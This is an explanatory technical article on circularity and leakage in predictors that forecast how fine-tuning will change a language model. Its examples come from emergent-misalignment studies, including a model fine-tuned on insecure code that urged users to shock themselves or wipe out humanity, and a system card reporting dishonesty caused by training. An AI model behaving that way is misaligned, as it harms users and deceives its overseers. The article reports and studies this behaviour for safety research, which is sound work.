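# Circularity and leakage in predictors of fine-tuning outcomes built from fine-tuned models

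## What these predictors do and how they are built

A predictor of fine-tuning outcomes forecasts how a language model will behave, or how well it will score, after further training on a particular dataset. Developers can use the forecast to drop or repair a bad dataset before training on it. Researchers build many of these predictors from models that are already fine-tuned, which makes the predictors hard to test. If the test dataset, or a closely related one, also helped to build the predictor, a good score may reflect only recall rather than an ability to forecast. This problem, called circularity, is a form of leakage, in which a predictor has information during a test that it would not have when used on a new dataset.

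### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge body of writing. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller dataset, often of prompts paired with the responses they want. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand clinical questions and answers.

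Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Take one weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (4,096 by r) and A (r by 4,096). The model then computes with

W′ = W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, is small. At r = 32 the two matrices together hold about 262,000 numbers, under 2% of the original. That pair is the adapter.

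An adapter is a convenient record of what fine-tuning did, because s·BA is the whole change that training made to W. Joining the changes from every layer into one long list gives a difference vector. Subtracting the model's average activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) before fine-tuning from its average activations afterward, on the same texts, also gives one.

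### Why anyone wants the answer in advance

A bad fine-tuning run wastes computing time, but it is more worrying when a run succeeds at its task and also changes the model's behavior elsewhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount the standard example in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It told some users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violent ways of getting money fast, and argued that humanity should be wiped out.

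This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad data produces broad bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues apply the term only if fine-tuning causes the increase in bad behaviour, both the prompts and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change is not just a loss of competence. So a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice does not count, and neither does one that has become incoherent. Other groups have since produced the effect in many models, with adapters as small as rank 1, and with data whose individual examples look harmless.

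The behaviour a dataset will induce can be hard to spot by reading the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which machine-learning researchers named that behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would score 50%. A frontier language model was correct in 86%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", and that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, but this made the model worse at business tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year from a $500 start, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the maximum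 effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the lower "High" setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787 respectively. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to scammers and negotiated worse deals.

Ye and colleagues attribute the dishonesty to a business-skill dataset, but Anthropic writes of "training" and, in the same passage, "training environments". The second phrase usually refers to reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own responses and receives rewards for them. Anthropic gives no figure for how much this training contributed. The case shows why a developer would want a good forecast, but it can't be used to test one. A predictor that needs a fixed dataset as input might not have applied to it at all.

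### The problem as a function, and the table behind a test

Write M for the base model, D for the dataset and H for the training settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the LoRA rank. A training procedure A turns these into a fine-tuned model, and an evaluation E turns that model into a number or a yes-or-no verdict, the outcome y:

M′ = A(M, D, H), y = E(M′).

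The predictor is a function F that takes the same three inputs and estimates y with less compute, without running A in full. The candidate dataset is the one whose outcome F forecasts.

The outcome y depends on the details of the evaluation E. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which each question concerns a model, a dataset and a failure mode such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user against the facts). They gave every model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. The outcome is "yes" if the rate of misaligned answers rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless fine-tuning typically changes it for that model. A different evaluation, such as an open-ended conversation with an auditor, could give a different outcome for the same run. Training with a different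 random seed could also change the outcome, and Domingues and colleagues, for instance, trained each of their combinations only once.

To test a predictor, a researcher needs a table of runs with known outcomes. Here is a tiny invented one, in which the outcome is the percentage of misaligned answers after fine-tuning:

| Run | Base model | Dataset | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen | insecure code | 20 | 13 |
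| 2 | Mistral | insecure code | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | Qwen | bad medical advice | 30 | 29 |
| 4 | Qwen | cooking questions | 2 | 3 |

The builder fits the predictor on one part of the table, the training set (for example, runs 1, 3 and 4), and checks it on the rest, the test set (here, run 2). Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time, until every run has been in the test set. With four runs held back one at a time, this takes four fits.

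The other terms are ways to score the forecasts. Correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.89 in the table. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared miss. The misses in the table are 7, 7, 1 and 1 points, and their squares average 25, so the RMSE is 5 points. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" run has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" run. If 10% or more misaligned answers counts as a "yes", runs 1 and 3 are the "yes" runs. The "yes" run has the higher forecast in three of the four yes–no pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

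AUC measures only how well a predictor ranks runs, so a predictor can have a high AUC even when its probabilities are far off. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, where lower is better. Accuracy would be misleading on their test set because only about 22% of the cases are positive, so a predictor that always answers "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

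Each row of such a table is a whole fine-tuning run, which takes a lot of compute, so rows are scarce. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues holds over 5,000 questions, but they come from at most 544 runs (17 models on 32 datasets), each of which can supply one question for each of 16 failure modes. Half of the 32 datasets are versions of two text collections with different kinds and amounts of bad examples mixed in. The rows in the invented table overlap in the same way. Runs 1 and 2 share a dataset, and runs 1, 3 and 4 share a base model. When cross-validation holds out run 1, the fit still includes run 2's outcome for insecure code.

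### Building a predictor from earlier fine-tuned models

A source model is a fine-tuned model whose weights, activations or measured outcome are used to build a predictor. Builders use source models in three main ways.

One is to extract a direction. The builder takes from a source model a vector v that separates it from the original model, or separates its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Next the builder runs the n examples of the candidate dataset through the base model, records an activation vector h(xᵢ) for each example xᵢ, and projects:

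score(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)·v / ‖v‖.

The score measures how far the data lie along v on average. If v points towards misbehaviour, a high score predicts misbehaviour.

Some evidence suggests that directions of this sort matter causally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a subspace, a small set of directions, and removed it from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was 0.0%, even in a version that kept the direction associated with ordinary assistant behaviour. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left misalignment at 27.5%.

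But a direction found in one fine-tuned model may not work in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's direction from its activations reduced its misalignment, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model increased that model's misalignment. These are interventions on existing models, and neither study involved forecasting a new run. The second result still matters to anyone building a predictor, because it shows that a direction that works on the dataset it came from can have the opposite effect on another, which a test on only the original dataset would not reveal.

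Another way is regression on a table of past runs. The builder describes each run by a handful of numbers and fits a formula from those numbers to the outcome. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, did this with more than 1,300 runs and report an RMSE of 1.47 percentage points on 370 that they held out. The regression of Chen and colleagues has just four inputs:

- how often the failure mode appeared across the training runs;
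- a score for how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure mode;
- the highest such score across all the failure modes, as a sign of broad corruption;
- how often the base model already picks the misaligned answer before any fine-tuning.

A language model produces the two middle numbers by sampling the dataset and writing a short report on its corrupting patterns, which a second pass turns into scores. A logistic regression, a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then gives the probability. On the five most capable models, with datasets also held out, it reached an AUC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Putting the same four numbers into a prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly as good an AUC, 0.785, but a worse Brier score, 0.206. Fitting on past runs therefore mostly made the probabilities more accurate, since the inputs already contained most of the information needed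 for the ranking, although one of them, the failure mode's frequency, itself comes from past runs.

The remaining option is to train a language model on past datasets and their outcomes so that it learns which features matter. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Inkling, on their training questions. Its AUC rose from 0.553 to 0.682 when the targets were only the yes-or-no outcomes, but barely changed, at 0.542, when the target was written reasoning. A builder can also train a model to forecast the outcomes of its own fine-tuning. Without such training, the target models did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.448.

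### Predictors that use only the model before fine-tuning

Some predictors don't use source models. The simplest method is to show a strong language model a sample of the data and ask for a probability. Chen and colleagues tried this with 17 frontier models, which had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Other predictors use the base model's internals, as in *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). One of its forecasts, 23.2%, was in the right direction but well below the 63.4% that fine-tuning produced.

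One can also hold the dataset fixed and vary the base model. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which of two variants would score higher after the same fine-tuning. The obvious indicator, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts a body of text. It did worse than chance. On commonsense reasoning, the variant with the better perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs. The variants' scores on retrieval questions, measured before fine-tuning with five worked examples in the prompt, correctly predicted the better variant in 70 to 77% of pairs, depending on the task. The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, each of which appears in 49 pairs.

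Looking only at a predictor's inputs can put it in the wrong group. Zeng and colleagues later trained a classifier on their indicators, which raised accuracy on commonsense reasoning from about 69% to 75%. Every input to that classifier comes from a model before fine-tuning, but the classifier learned its rule from the scores of *fine-tuned* variants. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a lasso regression (a linear fit that sets many coefficients to zero) to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the original model's activations. Both count as predictors built from source models because they were fitted to measured outcomes.

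Suppose the hospital wants to fine-tune a model on its discharge letters, and a vendor offers the predictor from the invented table, with its RMSE of 5 points. Nothing in the table resembles a discharge letter. The predictor might be equally accurate for the letters, or only for further runs on insecure code, or only for Qwen models. The hospital can't tell from the RMSE alone which datasets the predictor is reliable for.

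## How a fine-tuned model carries its training data into a predictor

A difference vector contains a good deal of information about the dataset that produced it, as well as any general trait the builder wanted to extract. A predictor made from such vectors can therefore score its own source datasets correctly just by matching them to this dataset-specific information.

### Traces of the dataset in activations and weights

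In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a fine-tuning dataset can be read from a model's activations on unrelated text. They used 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that state false facts, six on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six on a word-guessing game, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. They ran each model and the original it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 samples of web text. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the samples.

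They decoded these difference vectors in two ways. The first inserts the vector into a short prompt and lists the most likely next tokens. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The second adds the vector to the model's activations as it generates text, which produced text much like the fine-tuning data. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Researchers use this model as a standard example of emergent misalignment, but its difference vector most readily reveals the subject of its dataset.

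Minder and colleagues gave the decoded vectors to a GPT-5 agent that could also ask the models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

Their explanation is overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset have some content in common, so a constant shift of the activations towards that content lowers the training loss. When they restored the part of the activations along the difference vector to its original value, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary web text, but the Gemma model didn't.

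The trace is much weaker when the training data is broad. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. Mixing unrelated chat data into the bad-advice datasets also weakened the trace, but the models still became misaligned, so the strength of the trace is a poor guide to how misaligned a model is. This is a problem for misalignment predictors because they are often built from models fine-tuned on narrow data, where the trace is stronger.

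Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, measured how much of this information is specific to one dataset. He trained 36 adapters on a small Qwen model, two for each of 18 public datasets in five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories). He then used a simple classifier to identify each adapter's source from summary statistics of its weights or of its activations on 200 neutral prompts.

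When the classifier was trained on the other adapter from the same dataset, it identified the dataset correctly every time, compared with under 6% for guessing. For adapters from unseen datasets, it was much less accurate at identifying even the domain, scoring 61% from activations and 42% from weights, compared with 20% for guessing. The 42% may be due to chance, since its 95% interval, calculated with whole datasets as the unit, runs from 19% to 64% and so includes the guessing rate.

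In a pilot version of the study, the classifier identified domains with 100% accuracy. That test held out one of the two adapters from each dataset and left the other in the training set. Rane ran a control that shuffled the labels, giving each dataset an arbitrary domain. The classifier still did well, which showed that it had been recognising datasets rather than using anything about their domains.

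Rane also trained a third adapter for each dataset on a new sample of its examples. The classifier still identified the dataset in 98% to 100% of cases. For 15 of the 18 datasets, the new sample was largely different text, so the trace mostly reflects the dataset's general characteristics. Testing a predictor on new examples from a dataset used to build it therefore doesn't show whether it works on new datasets.

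Weights also contain information about the size of the training dataset. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 2,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on image sets of known size. For each layer of a new adapter, they found the known adapter with the most similar singular values (numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs), then took a vote across layers to predict the dataset size. On sets of one to six images not used to build the method, the prediction was exactly right 69% of the time and off by 0.36 images on average. Smaller datasets produced larger weight changes, and using only the overall magnitude of the change gave the exact size 65% of the time.

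The models were image models and most of the datasets were tiny, so the figures won't apply to language models. But the same cue could confound a misalignment predictor. If the harmful datasets in a collection are usually smaller than the harmless ones, the length of the difference vector may separate them, and the predictor will have learned to measure dataset size.

Changing the base model may not remove the training data's trace either. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) found that different models fine-tuned on the same dataset had very similar distributions of adapter weights. This evidence comes from comparing plots for two datasets, so it is suggestive at best.

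### The circular term

Suppose a builder has n datasets. Write dᵢ for the difference vector from fine-tuning on dataset i, and let yᵢ be +1 if the model became misaligned and −1 if it didn't. The simplest misalignment direction is the average of the difference vectors, with the signs taken from the labels:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ dᵢ.

To score dataset j, the builder takes the dot product of v with a vector of features xⱼ, which might be the base model's average activations on the dataset, as before, or the difference vector dⱼ itself. Separating dataset j's own contribution to v from everyone else's gives

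xⱼ·v = yⱼ(xⱼ·dⱼ)/n + (1/n) Σᵢ≠ⱼ yᵢ(xⱼ·dᵢ).

The first term is the circular one because it contains yⱼ, the label the predictor is supposed to forecast. As long as xⱼ·dⱼ is positive, this term raises the score of every dataset labelled +1 and lowers the score of every dataset labelled −1, even if the label is wrong.

If xⱼ is the difference vector itself, xⱼ·dⱼ is always positive. If xⱼ comes from the data before any fine-tuning, xⱼ·dⱼ is probably still positive, because Minder and colleagues found that adding dⱼ to the activations yields text like dataset j. This suggests that dⱼ points roughly towards the activations such text produces. A builder who has both vectors can measure xⱼ·dⱼ directly.

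*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to rank training examples, taking the dot product of each example's activations with a chosen direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each example changes a behaviour. The circular term is absent if the direction comes from contrasting prompts in the model before fine-tuning, because no dᵢ enters the direction.

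### Twenty-four datasets and a coin

The circular term shrinks as n grows, but it is not always negligible, as the following example shows. If we label each of 24 unrelated datasets +1 or −1 by coin toss, the labels mean nothing, so no predictor can beat an AUC of 0.5 on a new dataset.

If every vector has length 1, the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors here have 5,120 dimensions, the width of the activations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√5,120, or ±0.014.

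If the builder scores each dataset with its own difference vector, the circular term is 1/24 = 0.042. The other 23 datasets contribute small cosines with random signs, which partly cancel. Their sum is typically √23 × 0.014/24 = 0.0028. The circular term is 15 times as large, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

If xⱼ has a cosine of only 0.2 with dⱼ, the circular term falls to 0.2/24 = 0.0083, which is still three times the noise. On average, a +1 dataset scores 0.0167 higher than a −1 dataset. The noise in the difference between two scores is √2 × 0.0028 = 0.0039, so the gap is 4.2 standard deviations and the AUC is above 0.9999, even though the labels are coin flips.

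In general, the ratio of the circular term to the noise is c√(D/(n − 1)), where c is the cosine between xⱼ and dⱼ and D is the number of dimensions. Adding datasets helps, but slowly. With 1,000 unrelated datasets and a cosine of 0.2, the AUC on coin-flip labels would still be 0.74.

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that unrelated difference vectors point in random directions. Real ones don't spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured how far three misaligned models share a direction and, for comparison, did the same with matched random adapters. The random adapters scored 0.11, about eight times the chance level of 0.014. Treating 0.11 as the typical cosine between unrelated vectors makes the noise eight times larger, which changes the results a great deal:

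| Cosine between xⱼ and dⱼ | Circular term | AUC if unrelated cosines are about 0.014 | AUC if they are about 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.0083 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.0042 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The correct AUC is 0.5 in every row. Under the more realistic assumption, scoring datasets with their own difference vectors is still useless as a test. Scoring them with weakly related features also inflates the AUC, by an amount a reader could easily mistake for a modest real effect.

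The example also assumes that all the vectors have the same length and that the builder only takes an average. If the lengths differ, datasets with long difference vectors dominate v and have the largest circular terms. If the builder fits a classifier instead, the circularity is worse, because a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups totaling 24 points in 5,120 dimensions perfectly, whatever the labels.

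### When harmful datasets share a direction

One fair defense of these predictors is that if harmful datasets all push a model in the same direction, a new harmful dataset will also lie along v, so the predictor should use its overlap with the source models.

There is decent evidence that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one misalignment direction, as Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025. The directions they extracted had cosines mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, three misaligned models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice scored 0.90 on a measure where random adapters scored 0.11. Fine-tuning on the financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely relative to aligned ones, and fine-tuning on the medical advice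 had a similar but weaker effect on financial questions.

With that much sharing, removing the circular term would barely change the ranking. Suppose there are 12 harmful and 12 harmless datasets, and the harmless ones contribute nothing on average to a harmful dataset's score. If the harmful vectors have cosines of 0.8 with one another, the other 11 contribute 11 × 0.8/24 = 0.37 to the score of the twelfth. The circular term, which comes from the twelfth's own vector, adds 1/24 = 0.042, or about a tenth of the score.

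But the sharing depends on which datasets one compares. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted directions from a wider range of models and found these average cosines:

| Base model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
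| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a single misalignment direction. It compares the same content in two formats, yet its cosine is far lower than the one between medical advice and aesthetic preferences, which share a conversational format. Some of the similarity that looks like shared misalignment may therefore come from shared format.

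The insecure-code row shows how self-inclusion can hide a failure. Suppose the twelfth harmful dataset is insecure code, and the other 11 resemble the medical advice, each with a cosine of −0.04 to insecure code. Together, those 11 contribute −0.018 to insecure code's score, which is the wrong sign. Its own vector contributes +0.042, bringing the total to +0.023, so the predictor appears to get insecure code right. The predictor would have been wrong on a new dataset of the same sort.

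The same study's intervention, described earlier, agrees: removing one model's direction from the other raised misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found even less sharing. Its datasets contain aligned data but still cause misalignment, and the misalignment directions extracted from the resulting models were nearly orthogonal to one another. Soligo's result seems to hold for advice-style datasets, but a builder can't assume it holds for a new kind of data.

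Even a direction that many datasets share may track something other than the outcome. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, taught a Qwen model 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But the two versions scored about the same when projected onto persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as dishonesty, and both scored higher than matched true data. The projections tracked whether the data was false, as it is in many harmful datasets, but not how much misalignment it would cause.

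The builder has to remove dⱼ from v and score dataset j again to tell shared signal from self-inclusion. The score keeps its sign and most of its size if other harmful datasets push the model the same way, but drops to the level of the noise if it came from self-inclusion. This needs no new fine-tuning when v is a plain average, because the builder only subtracts yⱼdⱼ/n from v. The builder also has to remove any siblings of dataset j, or part of the circular term remains.

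Holding out a dataset can still bias its score, because difference vectors often share a component that comes from fine-tuning itself and is unrelated to misalignment. Removing a +1 dataset shifts the average of the remaining labels slightly towards −1, so the shared component lowers that dataset's score. With 24 coin-flip labels and a cosine of 0.11 between every pair of vectors, this would push the AUC down to about 0.01, meaning the predictor would rank almost every +1 dataset below the −1 datasets. The builder can cancel the shared component by averaging the +1 vectors and the −1 vectors separately and subtracting one average from the other.

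### A pipeline that picks features from paired models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a more elaborate method to derive a score for data from fine-tuned models. They wanted to know what kind of text emergent misalignment comes from. They used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and data from medicine, law and security. In each domain, they fine-tuned every model once on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers and once on 5,400 examples of good answers.

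They then ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation vector into a few active features out of 131,000 or more. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For each feature, they subtracted its average activity in the aligned model from its average activity in the misaligned one. They kept the 200 features with the largest increases in each domain as candidates.

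The researchers picked 25 to 39 candidate features per model, choosing those with descriptions that sounded relevant, such as jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. They amplified each of the 126 features in an aligned model, and 25 made the model misaligned while its answers stayed mostly coherent. They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features.

To look for circularity, one has to separate the data that built the features from the data that the features score:

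| Step | Data or models used | Did they help to build the features? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidate features | three harmful and three good datasets | yes |
| Suppressing misalignment | the models fine-tuned on the harmful datasets | yes |
| Ranking documents | one million web documents | no |
| Testing the ranking | new models fine-tuned on top-ranked documents | no |

The document ranking has no circular term, since no web document was used to build a feature. The comparison with an aligned model is also a good safeguard against traces of the topic, because medical vocabulary should become more active in both medical models, so most of it cancels in the subtraction.

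The comparison can't remove anything else that distinguishes the harmful answers from the good ones. All six datasets came from one release. Its makers generated them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and removed anything overtly dangerous from the harmful answers, so a feature could respond to the style of the answers that remained. Even with the matched control, most of the top 200 features seemed unrelated to alignment and concerned things such as the structure of a conversation or prompt. When Vetter and colleagues amplified 50 randomly chosen features from the same pool in each of three models, almost none produced coherent misalignment.

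The suppression experiments reuse the source models. For instance, strengthening one feature in the medical Llama model cut its misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. This is good evidence that the feature affects that model, but it isn't evidence about models fine-tuned on other data, because the feature was on the list partly because of how the medical model had changed.

In new runs, fine-tuning on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. This confirms that the ranking finds documents that increase a feature's activation when used for fine-tuning. It doesn't test whether those documents cause misalignment, because the runs measured feature activation, which was also used to select the documents.

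Vetter and colleagues tested for misalignment separately. The human-written documents didn't reliably produce it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, misaligned answers reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when GPT-4o-mini started from random documents. Across the four comparisons with Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high for the top-ranked documents as for the random ones.

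It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the features, because the top-ranked documents also went through an extra selection step, in which a language model scored them for quality and misaligned content. The researchers drew 1,100 random documents and used them all, without this step. A fairer control would put random documents through the same selection.

The pipeline would become circular if someone used its features to score the six datasets from which they were built. For example, if someone used them to forecast the effect of the harmful legal dataset, the features would already reflect how models changed after training on it. To remove that influence, they would have to select the features again using only the medical and security models, because selection isn't a plain average from which one can subtract a term.

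The published ranks give a rough idea of what would happen if one domain were removed. Of the 25 features that induced misalignment, 12 were among the 200 largest increases in all three domains, and another five were in two. These 17 would remain candidates whichever domain was removed. The other eight ranked that high in only one domain. For example, a Gemma 3 feature for text that advocates lethal force ranked 200th in the legal domain and 4,063rd in the medical domain, and it became less active in the security domain. Without the legal dataset, it would not have been a candidate. The share of features common to several domains is probably inflated, because Vetter and colleagues prioritized such features when choosing which to test.

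## Tracing the other routes by which outcomes leak in

Subtracting a dataset's own difference vector from v closes one route. The outcome can still reach the predictor through other steps, such as the choice of a layer or the wording of the evaluation questions. To find them, the builder writes down the whole pipeline, from raw data to reported score. For a predictor that uses a direction, it might look like this:

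1. Collect datasets and decide which to keep.
2. Fine-tune the source models.
3. Write the evaluation questions and measure the outcomes.
4. Record activations and rescale them.
5. Choose a layer, features and any scaling coefficient.
6. Fit the predictor.
7. Choose a threshold for "yes".
8. Decide which score to report.

At each step, the builder asks whether the result would have changed if the test datasets or their outcomes had been different. If so, the builder has to repeat the step in every fold (round of cross-validation) without that fold's test dataset, or settle it beforehand on other data.

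A builder can automate part of this audit by flipping the test dataset's outcome in the table, rerunning everything from step 4 onwards, and comparing the new forecast for that dataset with the old one. If the forecast changes, the outcome is leaking. This check misses choices a person made after looking at results and anything a language model was trained on before the project began.

### Eight types of leakage

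*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types, which make a good checklist for the audit. It draws on 22 papers that document errors in 17 fields, with 294 affected papers in all. By May 2024, their running survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

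| Type of leakage | What it looks like in a predictor of fine-tuning outcomes |
|---|---|
| No test set | The builder scores the predictor on the runs used to fit it. |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The builder computes averages, scales or principal components from all the runs. |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The builder picks the layer, attention heads or autoencoder features that best separate the outcomes of all the runs. |
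| Duplicates | The same dataset appears under two names, or the same run appears with two random seeds. |
| Illegitimate features | An input exists only after fine-tuning on the candidate dataset. |
| Temporal leakage | A language model makes the forecast after training on text that reports the outcome. |
| Non-independence | Sibling datasets sit on both sides of the split. |
| Sampling bias | The test includes only flagrantly harmful and plainly harmless datasets, but users will bring unclear ones. |

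Sampling bias is easy to introduce with good intentions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Someone building a predictor of fine-tuning outcomes introduces the same bias by dropping every run with an ambiguous rate of misaligned answers.

They also rechecked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four had leakage, and only those four reported that complex models beat logistic regression. With the errors fixed, the complex models were no longer substantively better, and in one paper their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The complex models had overfitted more easily to the spurious patterns. Leakage can therefore distort the ranking of methods as well as inflate their scores, which matters when comparing a predictor that uses thousands of activations with one that uses four numbers.

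Whether a feature is legitimate depends on what the user will have when making the forecast. In the benchmark from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster sees the first 20% of a training run and predicts the rest. A developer doesn't have that input when deciding whether to start a run, so it is fair only for deciding whether to stop one. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, but a developer can expect that sort of help only if they have already trained on similar data. Likewise, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested receives the outcomes of weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which a developer has only after fine-tuning those models.

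### Choosing a layer and rescaling the data

Choosing even one setting by its score, such as the layer, can inflate a predictor's AUC substantially. On the 24 datasets with coin-flip labels, 12 labelled +1 and 12 labelled −1, a useless predictor's AUC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the scores at Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's 48 layers were independent, the best of them would average about 0.77. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but the best of even five independent tries would average 0.64. Picking the best of several checkpoints, random seeds or ways of averaging the activations inflates the AUC in the same way, and picking the best of several thresholds inflates accuracy, if the builder reports it.

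Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with the threshold by choosing it on separate validation data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, separated only the prompts. They studied three misaligned models, chose one of 36 layers using ten validation prompts, and ran their final tests on nine other prompts. This protects their results from overfitting to the prompts, but all three models were used to choose the layer. Someone turning the method into a predictor would have to choose the layer again without using the dataset under test.

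Rescaling can also leak outcomes, even though it doesn't use them. Suppose the builder subtracts the average of all 24 difference vectors from each of them before running a leave-one-dataset-out test, which rebuilds the predictor without one dataset, forecasts that dataset, and repeats this for each. After the subtraction, the 24 vectors sum to zero, so the held-out vector is the negative of the sum of the other 23. As before, holding out a +1 dataset leaves the other labels skewed slightly towards −1. This tilts v away from the sum of the other 23 vectors, and therefore towards the held-out one.

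With unrelated vectors in 5,120 dimensions, this alone raises the AUC on coin-flip labels from 0.5 to about 0.8. If unrelated vectors have cosines of about 0.11, as in the more realistic version of the example, the AUC is about 0.54. The effect disappears if the builder computes the average from only the 23 training vectors, or replaces v with the difference between the two class averages.

### A forecast that depends on a scaling coefficient

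The method in *From Data to Behavior*, which its creators apply to a task they call Data2Behavior, shows how much one setting can matter. The researchers ran each candidate dataset through the original model, recorded the activations at the last token of every example, and averaged them at each layer into a vector h. They then asked the original model questions such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of h to its activations a at every layer:

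a′ = a + αh.

For instance, the forecast for a dataset meant to make a model like pandas is the share of answers that mention pandas. These datasets look harmless because the researchers filtered out anything that seemed related to the target. A language model told to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK wrote them.

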